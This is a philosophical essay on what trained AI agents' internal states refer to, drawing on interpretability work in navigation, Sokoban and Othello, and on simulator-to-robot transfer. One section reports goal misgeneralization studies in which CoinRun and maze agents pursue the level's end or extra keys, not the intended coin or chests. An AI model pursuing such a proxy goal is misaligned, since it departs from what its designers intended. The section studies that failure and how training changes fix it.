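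Meeting these conditions doesn't settle whether an agent is conscious. Shanahan notes that an agent built on a language model can be playing many possible characters at once, and that a user can rewind it to an earlier point and take the conversation in a different direction. People might spend time with such agents and decide that the usual vocabulary of consciousness doesn't fit them.

Shanahan accepts a brain in a vat as a candidate for consciousness because someone could reconnect it to its body. He doesn't accept pure thinkers, and he thinks belief in them relies on a dualist picture of consciousness as essentially private. Chalmers could answer that whether we can meet a being has no bearing on whether it has an inner life. But Shanahan denies that there is any such hidden fact. In his view, once people know how a thing behaves and works, and have agreed on how to talk about it, there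 is nothing more to find out.

### The objection from living bodies

Other critics think that experience depends on being alive, so neither a virtual body nor a metal one is enough. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Shanahan quotes, says that all our experiences come from our nature as living machines that sustain themselves and care about their own persistence. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that real artificial consciousness is unlikely if AI keeps developing as it is now, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

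Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, bases a related objection on how brains work. Neurons send one another discrete signals, but large parts of the brain also have electrical rhythms. These rhythms make neurons more or less likely to fire, and the firing affects the rhythms. A neuron can contribute to the activity of different groups depending on when it fires. Godfrey-Smith takes this picture from Bruno van Swinderen's research on flies, and he admits that the details may be wrong. If it is roughly right, a computer can't reproduce the process just by storing a number for each location in the brain and updating the numbers quickly, because it would only represent the rhythms, not have them.

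Defenders of digital minds often reply with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with artificial parts. They argue that if neither the person nor anyone else noticed a change, it would be strange to suppose that the person's experience had faded. Godfrey-Smith answers that the parts would not do exactly the same job. A signal might arrive a millisecond late or a hand might move a millimetre too far, and more replacements would bring more changes. Given these changes in behaviour, we would have no reason to assume that experience stayed the same.

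Small differences can't be the whole problem, because a person's own timing varies from day to day and nobody takes this as a sign that they are losing consciousness. Losing the large-scale rhythms would be much more serious, but a functionalist could include those rhythms in the functional role and ask engineers to build hardware that has them. Godfrey-Smith doesn't rule this out, but he says we would need a real version of the process, possibly in a different material, and he sees no reason to assume that anyone could make one.

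Seth's objection applies to the key-and-door network both on the tabletop and in the game, since the same chip could run it in both places. The robot has a body to look after, but a programmer could also build the self-maintenance that Seth emphasizes into the game. The agent could have an energy level that fell with every move and rose whenever it opened the door, and the computer could erase the network if the level reached zero. Although the energy would be virtual, the network really would be erased, so its survival would depend on how well it played. Seth would presumably say that the network still wasn't alive, because it wouldn't be constantly rebuilding itself from materials around it, as a cell does, but neither would a robot that only had to keep its battery charged.

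## What trained agents keep track of inside games and simulators

Kiela, Bulat and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Virtual Embodiment* that artificial agents could learn what words mean by living in video games. They started from Harnad's symbol grounding problem and argued that the best way to teach a machine what "bumping into a wall" means is to have it bump into walls repeatedly. A physical robot would probably need much longer than a human lifetime to learn a language this way, because the learning methods of the time required millions of examples even for narrow tasks. Virtual agents could bump into walls far more quickly, and developers could make the virtual world more complex as the agents improved. The researchers also set out a six-level scale, topped by agents that pursue several goals at once, communicate and plan in an unpredictable world. Most work at the time had not got past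 the second level.

The proposal assumes that an agent that keeps hitting virtual walls will develop states about walls, but it might learn something else that works equally well. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (Jansen, 2021) describes how text adventures such as *Zork* store their contents. A mailbox is an entry with a name, a description and some yes-or-no flags, one of which records whether it is open. The player receives only sentences. An agent might type "open mailbox" because it has kept track of the flag, or because "open" tends to go with "mailbox" in the games it has played. In the first case, the long-arm role of its state extends to the stored entry, while in the second it extends only to the words. The agent would usually act the same way in both cases.

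### Three tests

The network in the key-and-door game raises the same problem. K makes the network approach yellow patches, and so far we have had to guess whether K depends on the key or only on the yellow. Three findings together would be good evidence that a state tracks the key:

1. Researchers can decode facts about the key, such as which square it is on, from the state.
2. The state changes with the key when the picture stays the same.
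3. If researchers alter the state, the agent acts as if the key had changed.

For the first test, researchers usually train a probe, a small program, to predict some fact from the numbers inside a network. A successful probe doesn't prove much by itself. The key appears as a yellow patch in the image, so a probe could find it there without help from the network. Researchers therefore compare their result with how well a probe does using the raw input or an untrained network.

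The second test needs a game in which objects can be hidden. Suppose the board has two identical chests, and the agent sees the key go into one of them before both close. From then on, the image is the same whichever chest holds the key. In the earlier notation, o is the same but w differs, so the agent needs its memory m to tell which chest to walk to, and a network without memory can't do this reliably.

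The third test is there because a network can carry information that it never uses.

The tests can show that K tracks which square the key is on, and that would be enough for K's role to extend beyond the picture. Even together, the three tests couldn't show whether K is about record 17 or about its replacement in the computer version of Twin Earth, because the network would get the same results with either.

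### Walls that never appear in the input

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) came close to carrying out Kiela and colleagues' example. They trained agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step an agent could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees to either side, or stop. Its only inputs were the coordinates of the goal and its own position and heading. It had no camera or collision sensor.

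In houses that were new to it, the agent stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in 95.1 percent of attempts. Without memory, it almost never succeeded. With memory, it also took fairly direct routes, scoring 62.9 percent on a measure that combines success with the shortness of the path. A hand-written method that follows walls, and was told the better direction at each one, scored 46 percent.

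The walls affected the agent only by stopping it. If it tried to move forward and its position hardly changed, it had probably hit something. A probe could detect from the agent's memory, with 98 percent accuracy, whether the last action had caused a collision, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe using just ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory reached 96 percent.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. They scored each plan by dividing the floor area it shared with the true plan by the area that appeared in either. The average score was 32.5 percent, against 12.5 percent when the memory came from an untrained network that had followed the same path. The maps are rough, and the network that drew them also used what it had learned about houses in general, such as that a corridor has two parallel walls. But it could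 use that knowledge with either memory, so the difference in scores must come from what the trained agent had stored.

In something like the third test, researchers gave one agent's final memory to a second agent and sent it on the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0 percent for efficiency and often skipped detours the first had made. Agents that started with an empty memory or an untrained network's memory are a better comparison than the first agent, which scored 62.9 percent. They scored higher than it did, but 13 points lower than the agent with the transplanted memory. That memory helped just as much on the journey back from the goal to the start, which would be surprising if it were only a list of moves.

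The researchers had trained the second agent to use memories of this kind, so the transplant shows that the memory contains a usable layout, but not that the first agent used it as a map. The first agent did use its memory for something, because its success improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

The memory in these agents gives functionalists a good example of a state whose long-arm role reaches a virtual object, because the agents had no picture of a wall at which that role could stop. When a memory helps an agent take a shortcut across floor that nobody has crossed, it is harder to believe a sceptic's objection that the memory is only about the agent's own failed movements.

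Two other results from the same experiments narrow the finding. Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps in the memories of agents with depth cameras and found no conclusive evidence of them. They suspect that sighted agents have easier ways to succeed, so better senses may lead an agent to keep track of less. They also trained a blind agent in a single house, where it memorized the shortest routes and succeeded every time, but it always failed in new houses.

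### Plans in a box-pushing game

An agent that sees the whole game can still develop complex internal states. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull, so a box in the wrong corner can make the puzzle impossible. Nobody had given the network a separate model of the game to plan with.

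The researchers guessed that, for each square, the network might represent whether the agent would later step onto it and from which side, and whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Probes decoded both far better from the network than from the board it received. When the researchers drew the decoded predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the arrows came to predict its later actions more accurately, although the board hadn't changed.

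The researchers then altered the agent's plans. In one set of 200 levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one, and it normally took the short one. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random patterns of about the same size. In another 200 levels, they tried to change the route along which the agent pushed a box. This worked 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random patterns. The box result was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2 percent compared with 31.5 percent for random patterns.

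The Sokoban network does very well on the first and third tests. The second test hardly applies to its boxes, because the whole board is always in view and the network receives it as a grid of symbols, almost a copy of what the simulator stores. A plan to push a box left could equally be a plan to change certain numbers in the next observation. Someone who thinks the network's states are about boxes will need evidence from a game where boxes can be hidden.

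### A board that the network never sees

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times after it is placed, so a list of moves does not directly give the colours on the board.

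Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. It had to predict legal next moves without being given the rules or a board. Othello-GPT isn't quite an agent in a virtual environment, because no simulator responds to its moves. It is connected to Othello boards through the program that generated its 20 million random training games, much as Dreamer 4's world model is connected to Minecraft through recordings.

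The network's first choice was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Another copy did almost as well when trained without any games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings, so the network wasn't just repeating games from memory. Probes of its internal state identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent, against about 26 percent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then changed the state of a single square inside the network and checked whether it predicted the legal moves for the changed board. It averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 had its predictions not changed. It also did well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

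Later research has mostly confirmed these results. Li and colleagues had needed a fairly complex probe, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that a simple linear one works if it is trained to distinguish "mine" from "yours" instead of black from white. Yuan and Søgaard, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), found board layouts in seven language models with up to 99 percent accuracy. Cao, Hindupur and Ba, in *From States to Dynamics* (November 2026), measured the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves, a stricter standard than whether its first choice is legal. The total rises during a game but is still only about 7 percent near the end. They also found that probes can tell legal from illegal moves, but they haven't yet shown that the network uses this difference.

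The network's input is a list of moves, so we can apply the second test in both directions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network treats two different lists that lead to the same board as equivalent, by checking whether it allows the same continuations after both. The network trained on random games passed 98 percent of the time. Li and colleagues' other network, trained on championship games, scored zero, even though probes could decode most of the board from it.

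The championship network was also fragile. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one in a hundred of its moves with another legal move, only 66 percent of its games stayed legal throughout. When they replaced one in ten, only 5 percent did. The other network kept at least 96 percent of its games legal even when they replaced half of its moves. Strong players make similar moves in similar positions, so a network can predict many of their moves by learning which moves usually follow which. Random play breaks up these patterns. The championship network was also trained on far fewer games, roughly 110,000, so the difference in variety may not fully explain its fragility.

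*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) instead kept the list of moves the same and changed the board. It used a variant of Othello in which only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the same opening can be legal in both games but lead to different boards. A network trained on both games kept track of both boards and of how likely each game was, and it treated the boards differently only on squares where they might differ. The researchers also found a small circuit that selects between the games. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, 48 percent initially went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Adjusting the circuit could raise this share to 68 percent or cut it to 1 percent.

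If someone gives this network an ambiguous opening, Harman's theory doesn't determine which board the network's states are about, because both games belong to its normal context. The theory didn't determine an answer for the person whom quantum events assembled in space either. Here, though, we don't need to choose, because the network's states represent two possible boards. A later move that is legal in only one game will usually rule the other out.

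Another experiment by Chawla and colleagues shows that a network's internal pattern does little by itself to determine which squares it represents. They trained a network on ordinary Othello and on a version with scrambled square names. The two sets of internal directions that encoded the boards looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set as a rigid whole raised the similarity to 0.98, while the same procedure gave only 0.68 for random sets. The network had learned one structure and connected it to two vocabularies. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) accordingly counts the convention that pairs each move word with a square as part of what connects Othello-GPT to the board. Block's two-factor theory would lead us to expect this, since the network uses the structure to make predictions, but something outside the network determines which square a state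 is about.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from CoinRun, a game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies and gets a reward for collecting a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

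These agents have a part called a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. On 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to them. The estimates were supposed to concern the coin, so the critic fails something like the second test in reverse.

The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but in all 114 cases in which the agent got that far, it went through the wall and kept going right. One part of the network had apparently learned to value the wall and another to move right, but neither had learned about the coin.

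An agent like this can still collect plenty of coins. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels after the coin had moved, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. Coins often lie on the way to the end, and the standard agent's small advantage could come from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Its success rate of nearly 60 percent is therefore almost no evidence about whether its states depend on the coin.

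Another game in the 2021 experiments resembles our key-and-door game. An agent explored a maze, collected keys and got a reward for each chest it opened with them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. The game displayed the agent's inventory in a corner of the screen, and sometimes the agent wasted the rest of the game trying to reach the keys pictured there. This looks like the mistake Harman's creature makes when it bites into wax fruit, or the agent's state may only ever have been about things that look like keys.

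### Why training can leave the content open

The CoinRun result follows from how such agents learn. Let s be the agent's position, c the position of the coin and e the end of the level. The programmer intends this reward:

R(s) = 10 if s = c, and 0 otherwise

But c = e on every training level. If the programmer had written "s = e" instead, the agent would have received the same rewards at the same moments. The learning program adjusts the network using only the observations, actions and rewards, so with the same random choices it would have produced exactly the same network. Training the agent to get coins and training it to reach the end therefore differ only in what the programmer intended.

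Harman's normal context doesn't help here, because it contains both the coin and the end of the level whenever the agent succeeds. A fictionalist might appeal to the programmer's intention, but that has the same problem as appealing to the instruction booklet.

A functional role is more informative because it also covers situations that never came up. When researchers moved the coin, they learned that the agent would run past it. On this evidence, the agent's state was never about the coin, so running past it was a mistake by the standard of the task but not by the agent's own. But the answer is only as precise as the tests. Researchers needed the permeable wall to distinguish "move right" from "go to the wall", and one could still ask whether the agent is moving right or moving away from where it started.

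Fairly small changes in training can teach an agent to seek the coin rather than its usual place. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2 percent of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and reports that agents could find coins anywhere after training on levels with coins scattered over only the last fifth. In the 2023 experiment, an agent continued to learn on levels with moved coins, without any rewards there, and turned back for coins that the standard agent missed.

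An agent that looked for cheese near one corner of a maze kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large area. In a different maze, agents that had learned to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time, so they had learned the colour more than the shape.

What K is about may therefore depend on choices that the designer of the key-and-door game never thought important. K could be about a particular square if the key always starts in column 3, row 5, or about yellow if nothing else on the board is ever yellow. A designer who wanted K to be about the key would have to vary the key's starting square and colour from game to game, and add some painted tiles that do nothing.

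### Game players built on language models

Agents built on language models have already been trained on a lot of human writing about keys, walls and pickaxes. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world* describes a project that placed 1,000 such agents in Minecraft. The neuroscientist Robert Yang presented the project in 2024. Each agent had a ChatGPT model connected to modules for memory and choosing actions. The article claims that when one agent asks another for a pickaxe, both know what "pickaxe" refers to in their world.

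This is roughly what Kiela and colleagues hoped for in 2016, and it could be true. If the word leads the second agent to find the right item and hand it over, the word is connected to something in the game, which it wasn't in a chatbot. But people who write about mining often mention pickaxes, so an agent could ask for one just because the conversation had turned to mining. The word and the need for the tool occur together in human writing, much as the coin and the end of the level did in CoinRun.

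Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), which combines Gemini with training in many 3D games, can follow instructions in games it wasn't trained on, and even in worlds generated by Genie 3. Success in an unfamiliar game is better evidence that the agent is keeping track of the world around it, because it can't have memorized the layout. It could still be drawing on knowledge from human writing, since most games let players cut trees with axes and open doors with keys.

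To separate the two, a programmer could change the rules so that keys do nothing and coins open doors. An agent that kept track of what objects do in its world should stop collecting keys after a few failures. An experiment with hidden objects would be closer to the second test. The agent would put its only pickaxe in a chest, and in half of the games it would see another player take the pickaxe out. When the agent came back later, the closed chest would look the same in every game, and the instruction would always be to dig for iron. An agent that tracks the pickaxe should open the chest if it didn't see the other player take the pickaxe, and start making a new one if it did.

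## What an agent's states refer to when it leaves the simulator

The agents in these experiments stay in their games, but robotics engineers often train a controller in a physics simulator and then run it on a physical robot, which is called sim-to-real transfer. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes simulated practice as still the main way to teach a robot hand to turn an object in its fingers. Suppose the object is a cube, and call the internal state that the controller needs to keep track of it C. During training, the only cubes that affect C are entries in the simulator's memory, but after the move to the robot, a solid cube affects it instead. Does C refer to the same thing before the move, just after it and a year later?

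### How a controller gets from a simulator to a robot

In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, an early success from OpenAI, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) set out to make a five-fingered robot hand turn a block to any orientation they chose. Learning this by trial and error takes millions of attempts, which would be slow on a physical hand and would break it. The training could be done in a simulator, but theirs was only roughly accurate. For example, it turned the joints directly, whereas the real hand moves them by pulling on tendons.

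Their solution was domain randomization, which means training in many slightly different simulators. At the start of each practice run, the program chose a new size for the block, within 5 percent of the standard one, and new masses between half and one and a half times the usual values. It also changed the friction and gravity. During the run it delayed actions, gave the block small random pushes and sometimes froze a position reading, because the real tracking system occasionally lost sight of a marker. To train a separate network to find the block in camera images, the program varied the lighting, the camera positions and the materials of everything in view.

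In the notation of the key-and-door game, each practice run i has its own rule for producing observations and its own physics:

o = Dᵢ(w)

(m′, a) = A(m, o)

w′ = Uᵢ(w, a)

The agent A never receives i, so it must either act in a way that works in every run or infer from its observations what kind of run it is in. When engineers copy A to the robot, sensors replace D and real physics replaces U. They hope the real hand will be similar enough to the simulated ones that A can handle it as one more variation.

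Learning the task took about 3 years of simulated experience in the basic simulator and about 100 years in the randomized ones, which OpenAI's computers simulated in 50 hours. On the physical hand, the controller trained with all the randomizations reached a median of 13 target orientations in a row. A controller trained without randomization had a median of 0, and one trained with everything except varied physics had a median of 2. The fully randomized controller still did much better in simulation, where its median was 50, the most that a trial allowed.

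A more recent controller, described in *Learning Robust Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation from Joint Sensors with Proprioceptive Transformer* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), must estimate the cube's position without vision. Its only inputs are the angles and speeds of the hand's joints and its own recent commands. These contain clues about the cube, because a closing finger stops early when it meets the cube, and a heavier cube pushes the fingers further down. The researchers first trained a "teacher" controller that received the cube's exact position from the simulator. They then trained a "student" to copy the teacher's actions using the joint readings alone, and also to estimate the cube's position and remove noise from the readings. C is whatever state inside the student carries that estimate.

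In simulation, the student's estimates were off by about 13.7 millimetres for a cube 55 millimetres wide. On the real hand, with no further training, the student turned the cube 11.83 times a minute and never dropped it in three one-minute trials. A controller trained on joint readings without a teacher turned it 3.83 times a minute. The student also turned a 65-millimetre cube almost as fast, although it had practised with the smaller size.

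Transfer from simulator to hardware still often works poorly. In *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026), the best controller averaged only 2.0 successful turns in a row on a different hand, even though its developers had measured the hardware carefully and randomized the simulator.

Yao and colleagues came close to the direct move into the physical world that Harnad had ruled out. But they moved only the controller, and they had given the simulated hand the same kinds of sensor readings as the real one. Harnad could also point out that turning a cube is a very small part of what he requires for grounding.

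### Four answers about the cube

Theories of reference disagree about C, mostly about the time before the move and the first day after it.

| What fixes reference | In the simulator | First day on the robot | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history | Simulated cubes | Simulated cubes | Physical cubes, or both kinds |
| Function given by training | Simulated cubes, or both kinds | The same | The same, unless training continues |
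| Designers' purpose | The physical cube | The physical cube | The physical cube |
| Present causal connection | A simulated cube | The physical cube | The physical cube |

On a causal-history theory, C is about the things that caused it. Only simulated cubes did so, and a physical cube that arrived this morning has not had time to affect what C is about. Putnam gives the same verdict on the first radio message from Block's traveller. After the agent has spent a year on the robot, physical cubes are a large part of C's history too.

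Other theories appeal to what a state is supposed to do. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes philosophers who think that a state's content depends on the proper functions of the structures that produce it, and that those functions depend on the structures' histories. Training kept the settings that made C follow the cube, so on this view following the cube is C's function. Every cube in training was simulated, which suggests that C is about simulated cubes. But OpenAI's program changed the cube for every run, so training rewarded the controller for following whatever was in the hand, not one particular cube, and a physical cube can be in the hand too. Training leaves open whether C is about simulated cubes or about whatever cube is in the hand, for the same reason that it left open whether CoinRun agents were pursuing the coin or the end of the level.

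The designers had a physical cube in mind from the start and would never have built the simulator otherwise. If their purpose fixes reference, C was about the physical cube before the robot was switched on. But the physical cube may be in a drawer while the controller practises, so C would be wrong about its position nearly all the time, during a process that rewards accuracy. A defender could say that practice in a simulator is a rehearsal, in which C can't yet be right or wrong about anything, but then it would be hard to explain what the 13.7 millimetres measures.

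According to the fourth theory, C is about whatever it is connected to now. The same essay attributes a view of this general kind to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom a creature's internal state and its present relations to its surroundings are enough to determine what the state is about. The computer scientist Philip Agre, in a passage quoted on a Rutgers course page, gives the example of a thermometer in room 11. It indicates "the temperature here" rather than the temperature in room 11 as such, because if it were moved to room 23 it would soon indicate the temperature there. Similarly, C would indicate where the cube in this hand is.

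A present connection isn't enough to fix what C refers to, since an engineer's thumb in the robot's palm might also produce C, and we would want to call that a mistake. Training must first make C a state for tracking cubes, and the connection can then determine which cube it is tracking. This combination seems better than either theory alone, and it also explains why C referred to something during practice.

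### Which context is normal

The table has no row for Harman's theory because the theory could support several of the existing rows. Harman says that engineers can test a car or a radio in a laboratory, but that we understand how it is functioning only by picturing it on the road or receiving a broadcast. He says the same of a brain in a vat, which we understand "by envisaging it as part of a person in the relevant environment". For the hand controller, the relevant environment could be either the robot or the simulator.

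The comparison with cars supports the view that the controller's states refer to the physical robot. A simulator is a sort of laboratory, where the controller is prepared for later use, much as a car is tested before it is driven on the road. But the simulator also produced all of the controller's settings, while a car's parts are made outside the laboratory that tests it.

Harman's examples rely on two standards for what counts as a normal context, and these usually agree. Receiving broadcasts is normal for a radio because that is what a radio is for, even if nobody has ever switched it on. Earth is normal for Block's traveller because the traveller's thoughts have usually functioned there. The standards disagree about OpenAI's controller, which spent the equivalent of 100 years in simulators and then ran on a robot hand for a few minutes at a time. Judged by its purpose, the controller's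 normal context is the robot hand, even before it has run there, but judged by its history, it is the simulator. If we counted hours, the simulator would remain normal for another century. Harman doesn't suggest counting hours and says only that a new context becomes normal "after a while".

Harman also discusses lenses that turn everything upside down, which suggest a third standard. People who put them on at first reach down for things that are up, but they gradually adapt and eventually report that the world tends to look the right way up again. Harman's explanation is that wearing the lenses has become their normal context. This standard depends on how well they have adapted, however long that takes. By this standard, a controller that works on the robot at the first attempt already has the robot as part of its normal context, because domain randomization adapted it in advance.

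However, good adaptation can't always be enough, because the traveller on Twin Earth is also perfectly adapted from the first minute, and Harman still doesn't count Twin Earth as normal straight away. The difference may be that "water" is a word for a kind of stuff, and speakers expect the samples to share something beneath the surface. The hand controller depends on a cube's weight and the way it slides, but on nothing else about what the cube is made of. C is more like a person's sense of which way is up, so the lenses seem the better comparison.

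### Slow switching

Philosophers have closely studied the period after the traveller arrives, though for a different reason. In slow-switching cases, which Richardson's *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory* traces to Tyler Burge (1988), someone moves to Twin Earth without knowing it and stays until their concepts have changed. Paul Boghossian (1989) used such a case to question whether people know their own thoughts if externalism is true. He argued that someone who thinks about water today and is later switched won't be able to say what today's thought was about, even if they have forgotten nothing, and he concluded that they never knew.

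The hand controller has no beliefs about its own states, so this problem doesn't arise for it. But the debate's accounts of what a switch does to a concept also apply to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* sets them out for a traveller called Oscar. A new concept of water may replace his old one. He may keep the old concept and add a new one, as Burge and Boghossian hold, so that "water" means H₂O when he recalls his childhood and XYZ when he orders a drink. His new concept may cover both liquids, or there may be no fact about which concept he is using.

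Jane Heal shows how hard it is to choose between the old referent and the new one. Suppose Oscar says that water is the only thing he drinks now, but that years ago he drank water with gin. The first "water" seems to be about the XYZ in front of him. If the second means the same, he is misremembering. But we could equally start from the second, which seems to be about the H₂O he remembers, and conclude that the first means H₂O as well. Heal suggests that the reference switches when samples from the new place, which Oscar remembers and can recognize, become the standard for what counts as "water".

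A controller like Yao and colleagues' has no such standard to replace. It works from its last ten readings, which cover half a second, and its settings stopped changing when training ended, so after a year on the robot it is the same as on the first day. If C has come to refer to something new in that time, the only possible reason is that the controller has a longer history. This is consistent with the causal-history theory, but it is odd that the passage of time alone should change what C refers to when neither the controller nor its surroundings have changed.

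Some controllers keep learning after they leave the simulator. *SERNF* (2026) describes one that learned to rotate a cube in simulation and then practised on a physical hand for seven 15-minute rounds, each with 1,000 adjustments to the network. A physical cube helped to shape that controller's states, much as Twin Earth shapes the states of a traveller who stays there. So it is reasonable to say that, after less than two hours of practice, the physical cube had replaced the simulated one as what those states refer to.

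Unlike Oscar, a controller can be in two places at once, because copies of the same trained network can run in simulation and on a robot simultaneously. Andrychowicz and colleagues compared the two settings with 100 trials in simulation and 10 on the physical hand. On the causal-history theory, C is about simulated blocks in every copy on the first day. If the present connection matters, the copy on the robot tracks a physical block while the others track simulated ones. The second description is much closer to what an engineer would say about the copies.

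Memory makes the question harder. Imagine a robot that uses a language model and keeps written notes. In March, while still in a simulator, it notes that the cube slips when it turns quickly. In June, on a physical hand, it writes, "The cube is slipping again, as it did in March." Heal's two lines of reasoning both apply to this sentence. Sanford Goldberg proposes that we should normally interpret a speaker by their present surroundings, but not if, for example, they mean to report a particular past event and would reject that reading once they learned their surroundings had changed. Engineers could tell this robot about the move and ask what it had meant, which they can't do with the hand controller.

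### Shared content or shared structure

Every row in the table predicts the same finger movements, so the controller's success on the robot doesn't show that it knew about real cubes all along. The controller will succeed if its states are related to one another, to its readings and to its commands in a way that suits both worlds. A network can have this shared structure whatever its states refer to, as the Othello network with scrambled square names showed.

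The structure may not even include a cube, since a hand might turn one by repeating a set of finger movements that works for anything of about the right size. Yao and colleagues tested a version of their student that had never learned to estimate positions, and it dropped the cube about 5 times a minute. A matching version that had learned to estimate them averaged one drop in three trials. Both used less accurate sensors than the best controller. This suggests that keeping track of the cube helps, but the first version had also not been trained to remove noise from the joint readings, which could explain part of the difference. The researchers also did not alter C directly to see whether the fingers would respond as if the cube had moved.

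Failures also show where the simulator stops matching the real world. OpenAI's robot hand sometimes got stuck when an edge of the block caught in a screw hole, which the simulator didn't model. It also did badly with a ball, perhaps because nobody had randomized the physics of rolling.

Block offers a middle position between shared structure and fully shared content. When two people each say, "I am in danger of being run over," they refer to different people, but their sentences share something that explains why both jump aside and determines who "I" refers to in each setting. Block counts this as an aspect of meaning. C could have a meaning of this sort, which picks out a simulated cube in the simulator and a physical one on the robot. Transfer would then be evidence of shared content in Block's narrow sense, but not that C referred to a physical cube before the move.

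Engineers already seem to interpret such states by their present surroundings. OpenAI's vision network was wrong about the block's position by 3.12 millimetres on rendered images like those it had trained on, and by 9.27 millimetres on real photographs. Calling the second figure an error assumes that the network's output is now about the block in front of the cameras. If the output were still about simulated blocks, its distance from the real block's position would not be an error. This practice doesn't prove the theory, since engineers would want to measure that distance in any case. But it would be hard to improve the network while believing that its output was not about the physical block.

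### Agents that arrive with human words

An agent built on a language model already has a vocabulary when it enters the game. Its word "key" comes from people who wrote about keys, many of whom had used metal ones. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that this kind of history may be enough for the word to refer to keys, even if the model has never had contact with one.

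Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he still refers to Peano, because a chain of earlier speakers connects his use of the name to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they wouldn't be referring to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model trained on Luke's sentence looks more like Luke than like the ants, though they leave open whether it belongs to our speech community in the way reference requires.

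Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever had already argued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that AI systems' words refer. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Cappelen and Dever think the standard theories suffer from "crippling anthropocentric biases" and, as they stand, don't apply to language models. Cappelen and Dever therefore try to describe a word's history in a way that would also fit AI tools. Mandelkern and Linzen think the standard theories may work well enough.

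Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that a word's history alone is too coarse to determine what it refers to. Wherever people have used the word "water" for H₂O, oxygen was also present, so the history doesn't explain why the word refers to water and not to oxygen. He also points out that Saul Kripke, whose work inspired these theories, required each new speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that some such intention may be necessary, but say it must be one a small child could have. It is an open question whether a language model has such an intention. An agent that asks a player which key they mean, and then uses the word in the same way, at least behaves as if it has one.

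Suppose the agent's word does refer to keys, and the agent sees the yellow patch in the key-and-door game and thinks, "There's a key." If only things that open physical locks are keys, the thought is false, like the traveller's message about water, however useful it is for winning. If a thing is a key because of what it does, the thought may be true. A simpler possibility is that the word already covers virtual keys, because its history includes a great deal of writing about games, in which the things that open doors are called keys. Mandelkern and Linzen note that the surrounding words can show whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird, without appealing to a speaker's intentions. Words such as "inventory" and "level" could similarly show that "key" means a virtual key. This reading seems the most natural, and it implies that the agent is right from its first move, with no need for a slow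 switch in what its word refers to.

The word supplies only the general idea of a key. The agent still needs something like K to connect it with this particular key, and the agent's two sources could conflict. In the version of the game where coins open doors and keys do nothing, "key" should still mean what people mean by it as long as the agent talks to them, so it is correct to say that the keys in this game are useless. But if a thousand such agents talked only to one another for years, and went on learning, they might start to call the coins keys. This would be a mistake at first, but on Harman's view it could eventually become correct.

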